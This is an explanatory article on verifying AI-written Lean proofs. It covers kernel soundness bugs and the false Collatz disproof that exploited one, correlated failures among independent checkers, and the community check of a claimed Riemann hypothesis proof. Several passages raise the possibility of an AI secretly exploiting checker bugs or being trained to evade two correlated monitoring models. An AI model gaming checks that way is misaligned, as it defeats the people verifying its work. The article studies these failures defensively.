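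Asher endorses a proposal by Jared Duker Lichtman for a coordinated project, which Lichtman estimates would need about 10 billion lines. Mathlib grew by roughly half a million lines a year between August 2025 and October 2026. At that rate, reaching 10 billion lines would take 20,000 years, or 2,000 years if careful experts needed only a tenth as many lines. Nobody could formalise all of mathematics soon with mathlib's current review process, even by running more bootcamps.

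Both sides want one coherent library in which each concept has a single definition. They disagree about how fast to go, which depends largely on whether AI can take over the reviewing.

Tau Ceti is an experiment in which, according to its own description, AI systems write and review the code, while people write the plans for what to formalise and the rules for review. AI reviewers are instructed to look for definitions that don't match their intended meaning and statements that are true only for trivial reasons. By October 2026 Tau Ceti had more than three million lines, making it larger than mathlib. It follows mathlib's design decisions but doesn't submit material to it. Mathlib's contributors are free to take and improve any of Tau Ceti's material.

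The two camps overlap. The Mathlib Initiative helps run Tau Ceti, and Avigad and colleagues ask people to support it. Two of their co-authors, Morrison and Commelin, had proposed a separate library for AI-written mathematics, named "merely true". *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* (thequantummilkman) discusses the proposal. Such a library relieves mathlib's reviewers of some work without lowering mathlib's standards.

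Tau Ceti's organisers accept that nobody should trust AI-written definitions at first. They hope trust will come as more theorems build on each definition and connect it to other areas. This plan is sensible because AI can attempt far more theorems than human contributors could, but an AI that misunderstands a concept may also choose the wrong theorems to test its definition. People can reduce this risk by writing the test theorems themselves, which is much less work than reviewing three million lines.

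It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers are. Tau Ceti has prototype systems in which people and AI judges compare reviews of the same change. Researchers have begun to measure reviewing ability with *MathlibPR*, a benchmark that uses mathlib's history to test whether language models can judge if a change is ready to merge. Auditors of AI systems who want to use AI to sort reports of failures would need comparable tests, built from cases that people have already judged.

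On 4 November 2026 the company Axiom released a 16-million-line Lean version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents it as the largest reusable library of formal mathematics ever built, though geometers will find out how reusable it is when they try to build on it. Every part of the Lean code links to the passage it formalises, so geometers can compare the two without reading the proofs.

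## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: bugs in the proof checkers

On 25 July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. Nearly a century ago, Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has never found an exception.

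Kumar had produced the proof with help from AI. It had no gaps marked `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a copy of nanoda, the main independent checker. But the proof was invalid, because it exploited a bug in the kernel. The events went as follows, according to Lean's release notes and de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*:

- About 21 July: Jeremy Chen reports a bug in nanoda, whose developers fix it.
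- 22 July: Lean's developers release a fix for a different soundness bug in the kernel, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- 25 July: Kumar publishes the disproof.
- 28 July: Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a small proof of `False` and reports the bug. Lean's developers post a fix an hour later and release a corrected version dated the same day.

`False` is Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. Nobody has settled the Collatz conjecture, so a disproof might have been genuine, but a proof of `False` can only mean that the checker is faulty. Such a proof also makes every other statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. For example, if 0 equals 1, multiplying both sides by any number shows that the number is 0.

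The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that even comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest, was vulnerable to the bug.

### Two bugs in two programs

The kernel's bug concerned inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their elements. For example, a user can define a family tree as a person and a list of smaller family trees. Programmers call this definition nested because the trees appear inside a list. To process it, the kernel creates an auxiliary type to replace the list.

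A type like "list" has parameters, such as the type of its items. A parameter is a phantom if none of the stored data depends on it. For example, the unit in "5 metres" could be a phantom parameter, since the computer stores the same 5 for "5 seconds". Lean's kernel dropped phantom parameters when it built the auxiliary type, so it never checked what users supplied for them. An attacker could supply an expression that broke Lean's rules and use it to derive a contradiction.

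Ordinary users were unlikely to encounter this bug, because the part of Lean that translates what people type would have rejected the expression. Triggering it required a metaprogram, which is code that can send definitions straight to the kernel.

nanoda did check these expressions, but the old version had a gap of its own. When an expression takes one component out of a structure, such as the x-coordinate of a point, it names the type of structure, and nanoda didn't verify that name. The invalid expression in Kumar's proof was one that exploited this gap. Lean's kernel never checked it, and the old nanoda checked it and wrongly accepted it. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

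Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works at the organisation that develops Lean, suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

Some people proposed restricting metaprograms. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

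### The arithmetic of a second checker

In slides from June 2026, Lean (2026) argued that disagreement between independent kernels reveals bugs that neither would catch alone. Kumar's proof produced no disagreement, at least with the older nanoda. How often should we expect that to happen?

Suppose Lean's kernel misses a random bad proof with probability p, and nanoda misses one with probability q. If the failures are independent, both miss it with probability pq, which is one in a million when p and q are each one in 1,000. More generally, the probability is pr, where r is the chance that nanoda misses a bad proof that Lean's kernel has missed. r equals q only if the failures are independent.

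Shared code makes r much larger. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from the kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". If half of each checker's failures come from shared code, both miss at least one bad proof in 2,000, which is 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

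Programs can also fail together without sharing any code. In N-version programming, a method first proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran them on a million tests. The programs were extremely reliable individually, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. If two programs each failed 1,000 of a million tests, for example, independence would predict about one failure in common.

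Difficult cases can produce this pattern. Suppose 1 percent of bad proofs are tricky, and each checker misses a tenth of the tricky ones and no others. Each checker then misses one bad proof in 1,000. Even if they fail independently on the tricky proofs, both miss one tricky proof in 100, which is one bad proof in 10,000, or 100 times the rate that pq gives.

Proof checkers probably have tricky cases in common. Carneiro observes that soundness bugs generally occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong. Two developers reading the same description of Lean could easily overlook the same possibility.

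When supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. The experiment did not show that extra versions are useless. The University of Washington course note *Probably not* suggests that their benefit may be additive but not multiplicative. Proof checkers also have an advantage over a majority vote, which two faulty programs out of three can win, because a single checker's rejection of a proof is enough to make people investigate.

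It is impractical to measure whether two very reliable checkers fail independently. If each misses one bad proof in a million and their failures are independent, both will miss the same bad proof only once in a trillion tests. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

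All of this assumes a random bad proof. Someone who wants a false theorem accepted will choose the proof, so whether any proof gets past both checkers, and how much work it takes to find, matters much more than the average failure rate. If finding a usable bug takes a week per checker, finding one in each takes about two weeks, plus the work of combining them. The second checker therefore roughly doubles the attacker's work instead of multiplying it by a thousand.

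Combining two bugs isn't always possible, because each checker has to accept every step of the proof. The kernel bug made it easy because the kernel ignored whatever was in the phantom position, so an attacker could fill that position with an expression designed to get past nanoda.

AI auditors who use two language models to screen the same transcripts should be equally careful about multiplying their error rates. The two models probably learned from much of the same text, and the audited system's training may have rewarded getting past both.

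### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thought the case exposed a deeper problem with Lean's design. Lean stores each proof as a complete object that other programs can recheck. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing these objects, which take a lot of memory, to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz case, the independent check failed along with the kernel.

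Two days later, de Moura reported evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel and had found further programming mistakes. nanoda caught all of them. Lean's developers made six fixes, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies as follows:

| Type of problem | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Soundness bug that also affected comparator, unless users ran a checker like nanoda as well | 1 |
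| Soundness bug that did not affect comparator | 2 |
| Possible soundness bug that did not affect comparator | 1 |
| Not known to affect soundness | 2 |

The bug in the first row is the best answer to Paulson. People who followed the recommended procedure with only the official kernel could have accepted a false theorem, and adding nanoda would have protected them. However, a deliberate search found this bug. No checker had flagged a proof that somebody believed, so Paulson's historical claim still seems true. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because the official kernel had very few known soundness bugs before 2026, so independent checkers had little to catch.

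Paulson's main proposal is to make kernels smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types. In Isabelle, developers construct these types from a few basic principles of logic, and a mistake in the construction can't lead to a contradiction because the kernel checks every step. He admits that constructing types this way is like "breaking rocks". He recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle (a verified version of HOL Light) to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

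Flyspeck shows the limits of this advice. HOL Light has a tiny kernel, but Adams's doctored file bypassed it. His remedy was to replay the proof in another system, which is much like storing proofs for a second checker. A small kernel and a second checker protect against different failures, so a project that accepts work from strangers has good reason to use both.

Lean's developers have since moved some way towards Paulson's position. Arthur Adjedj is leading a renovation of the kernel's logic and working on simpler kernels.

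### The bug hunt and the public arena

The searches continued through August, and on the 24th de Moura published a second postmortem, about the search for soundness bugs in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), dated 14 September, lists three more soundness issues that developers found through adversarial testing with AI and then fixed. The developers also added checks to the kernel to guard against bugs they hadn't found. The online version of comparator now runs nanoda by default, and the developers follow nanoda's updates daily to avoid running an out-of-date copy like the one that let Kumar's proof through.

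People found most of these bugs by asking AI systems to look for them. Some Lean users worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might secretly exploit a kernel bug instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI try this without being explicitly asked, only publicity stunts made to look as if one had.

Anyone can submit a proof checker to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs every entry on the same tests. The tests include both valid and invalid proofs, and the site ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. The developers added Kumar's exploit to the tests.

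In February 2026 Breitner listed five checkers, three of them serious and complete. By December the arena had 36. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing several versions of a program, which used to be a major obstacle. But the 36 checkers are not all independent. Some are modified copies, such as Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, which started from nanoda's code. Even checkers written from scratch may have the same blind spots if the same AI model wrote them.

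In late 2026 the arena had 247 tests with a known right answer. The official kernel got them all right, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*. The nanoda checker made no mistakes but declined two tests, and lean4lean got seven wrong. Because developers fix a kernel when it fails a test, a perfect score shows that old bugs have not returned but is much weaker evidence about bugs that nobody has thought to test for. AI developers face the same problem when they train a model until it passes a published list of past failures.

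### A checkmark without a kernel fault

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a screenshot in which Lean appeared to approve a tiny proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Ilunga (2026) explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that the company found the underlying bug while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review.

The bug was in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. By its logical definition, the function correctly returned an empty text when asked for a piece starting at an extremely large position. The compiled version, which the computer runs for speed, returned the whole text instead. A Lean option called `native_decide` lets a proof rely on the compiled version. One calculation therefore "proved" that the piece was empty and another that it wasn't, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction.

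Using `native_decide` adds an axiom that in effect makes Lean trust the compiler's answer, and the kernel correctly derived what follows from that axiom. Lean's command for listing axioms showed it next to the three standard ones. The checkmarks in the editor were misleading because they appeared even when a proof relied on extra assumptions. Listing the axioms would not have exposed Kumar's proof, which exploited the kernel itself and needed no additional axiom.

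The compiler matters even to people who avoid `native_decide`, because a checker is itself a compiled program.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Only a proof can show that a checker will never accept a false theorem. Carneiro has spent years working on such a proof for lean4lean. When Kumar's disproof appeared, Carneiro's proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the bug was. De Moura thinks finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

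Breitner wanted a faster route, so on 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each of its steps in a simple system of set theory. After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow, and Breitner gave it up. The attempt also produced a useful tool that constructs any Lean inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the construction follows the expected rules. This is close to the laborious work Paulson had recommended.

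The project led to con-leche, a checker written in Lean. De Moura reports that Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, wrote both the program and a proof of its consistency. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement is an element of that set. The set for `False` is empty, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`.

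This rules out programming mistakes in the checker's algorithm, including the kind that Kumar exploited, but the guarantee rests on several assumptions.

One assumption is that set theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency, so a proof like this has to assume something. Mathematicians already knew that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory stays consistent after adding an axiom that infinitely many very large infinite sets of a certain kind exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), by Mamino and Lorenzo Bresolin, proves a closer connection. A statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in this extended set theory. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so if it had a genuine disproof in Lean, it would also have one in the extended set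 theory.

Another assumption is that the official kernel correctly accepted the consistency proof. A bug in that kernel would matter only if the consistency proof happened to depend on it, and people can recheck that one proof with nanoda. The assumption looks circular, since con-leche was written because of doubts about the official kernel, but it is much less risky than relying on that kernel for every proof anyone submits.

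The compiler and the software that runs compiled Lean programs must also work correctly. To reduce the risk of a fault there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler could affect con-leche, but Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same fault. The two checkers share an algorithm, but this is much less of a problem than it was for lean4lean, because the shared part has a consistency proof.

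Since October 2026, Lean has included the proof checkers con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command rechecks a project with all four and the official kernel. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if the computer's memory becomes corrupted. In November, people used con-leche to help check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Project size is now a major difficulty. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, about 20 times as many as mathlib. De Moura says the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to such projects. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.

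## Checking AI-written proofs: OpenAI's October 2026 papers and the Riemann hypothesis

Even a perfect checker establishes only that a file proves the formal statement it contains. On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, the leader of the human Fermat project, set out four questions in the Xena post. Buzzard thinks people should ask them before believing that a theorem is correct because somebody checked it in Lean:

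1. Does the formal statement match the claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The third question still matters after the code compiles, because Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a file can display the right statement while giving one of its symbols a different meaning. The comparator tool guards against this by checking the theorem against a trusted file. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, comparator also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Its "paranoid" mode runs extra checkers in case the kernel has a bug.

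Computers can therefore answer every question except whether the formal statement matches the claim.

### Two bad versions of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Slightly rearranged, Buzzard's example of a faulty attempt to state it in Lean looks like this:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
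```

Lean compiles the definition without errors, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a and b to be positive would fix it, since c would then have to be positive too.

People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author wrote instead that for all positive a, b and c there is some n of at least 3 for which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks similar but has a very short proof. If a³ + b³ differs from c³, n = 3 works. If they are equal, then a and b are both smaller than c, so a⁴ + b⁴ is less than c × (a³ + b³) = c⁴, and n = 4 works. Every checker would accept this proof, even though it has almost nothing to do with Fermat's Last Theorem.

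In August, Anthropic's Claude produced a 13-million-line formal proof of the real theorem. Buzzard opened it in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete a user's files, and told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Compiling it required the borrowed machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. The statement of the theorem fits on one line, so a person could read it in a minute.

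### When the statement is the hard part

For other theorems, reading the statement is the harder job. The classification theorem lists the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry. There are several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof whose statement uses definitions from Tau Ceti, the AI-written library. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of them matter, because they contain the definitions, and has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture is 10,000 lines long and poses the same problem.

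Buzzard considers Axiom's proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against a definition that describes the wrong group, since the right group would then probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But it is no evidence against a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every simple group, the theorem would be true and trivial. Somebody has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out, or build on the definitions until a fault shows, as happens in mathlib.

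### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers with new results from many areas of mathematics. OpenAI reported that its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

Buzzard estimates that around 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, but elsewhere in the post he counts 290 theorems with code, which would be 40 percent of the papers. For about 38 of the 290, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete.

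One of these papers proves, without restrictions, Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. However, the main theorem in the Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. Comparator would not expose this difference, because it compares a proof with whatever statement somebody puts in the trusted file, and that statement could be the corollary.

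A sign error has led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Three out of roughly 400 such papers is a low rate, but it counts only errors found so far. Lean would very likely have caught the sign error, because a step with the wrong sign usually doesn't follow from the step before.

When Buzzard wrote, nobody had systematically asked the four questions about the release, though he had no reason to expect failures. Outsiders could do much of this work. Neal McBurnett downloaded all of OpenAI's Lean proofs, checked them and published the tools and results. McBurnett (2026) says in *After the heroes* that he didn't understand any of the proofs. He didn't need to, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. But somebody had to compare the code with the papers to find out that 38 files leave out the main theorem.

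Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts that he believes claims Lean has verified, but he calls this belief basically an appeal to authority. That is true for a reader who hasn't run the check. But anyone with a large enough computer can run it, and the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's reputation. Readers have much less evidence for the papers that came without Lean code. They can't weigh the reputation of the mathematicians involved, because OpenAI listed only itself as author.

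A much smaller case suggests that overstated claims are common even when all the proofs are valid. An AI model writes the website Artificial Wasteland, which asked Buzzard's questions about its own 26 Lean files. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives these results:

- **Matching claims:** thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. AI agents did the reading, and reported twenty further discrepancies that the site has yet to deal with.
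- **Compiling:** two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean.
- **Axioms:** eight theorems relied on an axiom that the site had promised to avoid.
- **Validity:** after repairs, six kernels accepted all 26 files.

The problem with the axioms arose although nobody had edited the files. The site shows the cause with a test file containing one easy theorem about even numbers. Lean 4.35 listed two axioms for it, and Lean 4.36 listed three. Lean fills in some routine steps by searching its library, and in the newer release the search found a different proof of the same fact. The theorem's meaning didn't change. The same kind of switch affected the site's eight theorems, so the published descriptions of their proofs became wrong. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions named a particular version of Lean. People who report evaluations of AI systems have even more reason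 to record exact versions, since updating a model can change the result itself.

OpenAI's latest release has the same kind of gap. In December the company posted six papers about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard smooth sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also include a claim that there are infinitely many, which the Lean check does not cover.

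### The written proof and the Lean proof

Before this release, OpenAI had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The company published a paper together with a Lean version. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), by the leader of Flyspeck, lists the result (for fluids with an outside force) among formalised theorems, along with the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem.

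Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean version does not show that the written paper is correct. An AI translating a written proof into Lean typically revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the original argument. If the written proof contains a mistake, the AI can succeed only by finding a different proof.

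They tested this on a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

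The written proof and the Lean proof can also differ when both are correct. For example, if a square table of numbers is symmetric about its diagonal and is multiplied by itself as a matrix, the diagonal entries of the result never add up to a negative number. The written proof changes coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal is zero, and the sum is then the squares of the diagonal entries added together. ChatGPT's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates and adds the squares of all the original entries. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the written method gives 3² + (−1)² = 10, and the Lean method gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10.

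Bastounis and colleagues found two such mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work:

- One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution by using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result.
- The paper bounds an effect of pressure by citing a known theorem about a certain operator. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operator and reaches a different bound, which involves an extra quantity.

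They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the final theorem. The mismatches therefore don't affect people who rely only on the theorem. They matter to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives elsewhere, because nobody has shown that Lean checked it in that form. Flyspeck similarly made the Kepler conjecture certain but left the correctness of the original 1998 text uncertain.

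They also prove more generally that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program halts. This rules out a method that translates every possible text faithfully. It has little bearing on ordinary papers, just as Turing's theorem did not prevent volunteers from determining whether each of 181 million machines halts. ChatGPT took just over three minutes to point out each of the two mismatches, although the authors found confirming them by hand slow and delicate.

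Some new tools make the comparison easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) displays each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the paper, so authors can confirm the match without reading Lean proofs. On a paper about neural causal models, the tool proved 20 of 29 results and showed that two minor ones were false and could not be repaired. A tool that only looked for a proof of the main theorem could easily have missed the false results. *FaithSieve* (2026) works on single steps of a written proof and treats a Lean result as strong evidence only when the Lean statement matches the step.

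### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. Alpöge published no written proof because his versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that this avoids the problem Bastounis and colleagues describe, since there is no written argument for the Lean code to differ from.

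The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Slightly rearranged, the formal statement that mathlib already contained looks like this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 →
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) →
    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
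```

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the statement's conditions one at a time to show what each is for. Without the condition that excludes −2, −4 and so on, −2 would be a counterexample.

David Loeffler, who built this part of mathlib with Michael Stoll, first announced the statement without the condition s ≠ 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the difficulty at 1. The zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so mathlib's version has a junk value at 1, about −0.977. If that value had happened to be 0, the statement without the condition would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since it isn't 0, the condition makes no difference, and the two versions can be proved equivalent in Lean. People had therefore found and discussed the statement's weak point before anyone had a proof to check.

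Alpöge's files prove four more theorems, three of them about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. The definitions for those three came with the release, so they had not been through mathlib's review. Two of these three theorems require the real part of s to be strictly greater than 0. They would be false with "at least 0", because some L-functions have zeros where the real part is 0. A reader has about twenty lines to check, including mathlib's definition.

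### One day of checking

Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran checks on the day of the release and published the results as they came in. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists these successes for 20 November:

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted all | about 18:17 |
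| nanoda, whole proof | Accepted, in 28 minutes on 80 threads | 19:05 |
| con-leche, whole proof | Accepted, in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| con-leche, comparing statements | All five theorems match | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all, five of them on a second attempt | about 21:55 |

The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. This rules out the possibility that someone kept the statement of the hypothesis but changed the definition of the zeta function it relies on.

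nanoda and con-leche didn't work on Alpöge's source code. They read an export, a 62-gigabyte file that lists every definition and elementary step of the proof. It contains no programs that could interfere with a checker, which is the protection Adams had recommended after Flyspeck. Dozens of people compiled the source and obtained the same export file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This doesn't make the proof any more valid. It shows that they were all examining the same proof, so a checker's verdict on one person's file holds for everyone else's. It also makes it very unlikely that one faulty or compromised computer produced the result.

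The community wrote a separate file that contains a statement of the Riemann hypothesis and imports only mathlib. Comparator and con-leche each confirmed that Alpöge's theorem has exactly that statement.

Several tools did not accept the proof at first:

- The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean 4.36 stopped because they didn't support one of the proof's type definitions. A newer con-leche supported it and accepted the proof.
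- The supplied lean4lean couldn't read the core library of the older Lean release that the proof uses. Sutherland built a version that could.
- lean4lean reached its limit on the number of steps in five files. All five passed when Sutherland raised the limit.
- The official kernel had not finished with the export by 22:05, when Sutherland last updated the page. It uses only one thread, so it is much slower on a file of this size.

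Sutherland recorded these cases as "declined", "not applicable" and "running", rather than as acceptances or rejections, and published the logs. A checker rejects a proof when it finds a step that breaks the rules, and these programs had stopped or were still running without finding one. The BB(5) deciders had a similar third answer, "unknown". AI auditors could also report inconclusive tests separately, because a test that crashed is easy to mistake for one that the system passed or failed.

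Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University also compiled the code after Sutherland, according to Torres. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo compiled the files, listed the axioms and ran both the official kernel and nanoda on the university's servers, without errors. He also links to another rebuild by Elliot Arledge. On 21 November at 13:55 UTC, about 21 hours after Sutherland's first complete compilation, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their announcement goes through each of Buzzard's four questions, but it doesn't certify the definitions for the Dirichlet L-functions.

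These checks were not fully independent of Claude, which had helped to find the proof and had written con-leche. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran them with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This would be worrying if all the evidence had gone through Claude, but nanoda and the official kernel are years older than the proof, con-leche has its own consistency proof, and anyone can download the export and run a checker without AI. Sutherland estimates that con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, far less than Buzzard's borrowed machine had.

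The check took only a day partly because so much was ready. Experts had already vetted the definition, comparator existed, and Breitner had just finished con-leche. The community would have needed much longer if the hypothesis, like the classification of finite simple groups, had required 5,600 lines of new definitions.

### The 76,000-line version

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original's length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

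Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact edition had passed every check by the next day. All 794 files compiled, the proof used only the three standard axioms, and comparator's paranoid mode ran six kernels in five hours. Rubinstein ran comparator without the sandbox because the Waterloo cluster doesn't allow it, but Sutherland's runs inside the sandbox gave the same result. The con-leche and con-ron programs supplied with Lean could handle this version. Sutherland had compiled it offline on two machines, and 听雨 (2026), in *黎曼猜想证明通过独立验证*, reports that the two machines' export files were identical. According to the same article, comparator also finished checking the original proof, and all five theorems matched.

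The two versions use different releases of mathlib. The text of the Riemann hypothesis is the same in both, but Sutherland found that some lower-level definitions differ. According to Artificial Wasteland, he says nobody has formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. The differences probably don't matter, since each proof passed against its own release.

Sutherland also tested the statement by using it. In 1976 Schoenfeld showed that the Riemann hypothesis implies a limit on the error in a standard formula for the distribution of primes. Sutherland proved in Lean that the hypothesis and this limit imply each other, and then derived the limit from the short proof. The check took about two and a half hours. Stating the limit doesn't require the zeta function, so a reader who doubts mathlib's definition of that function has another way to see what the theorem means. Mathlib's reviewers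 want the same kind of evidence when they ask for lemmas about a new definition.

### Certified but not yet understood

A day after the release, mathematicians could be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true but couldn't explain why. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of formalising a proof. The first is working through every argument until both people and computers can read it. The second is obtaining code that verifies the final statement and stopping there. Alpöge's release is an extreme example of the second, although he said he intended to understand the argument and explain it properly.

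Volunteers began to map the proof on the first day. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components. In outline, one very hard estimate limits certain sums over prime numbers from one side, and fairly well-understood analysis shows that a zero in the wrong place would violate that limit. Lean had accepted the whole proof, but the volunteers who mapped it had independently checked only two of the connecting steps.

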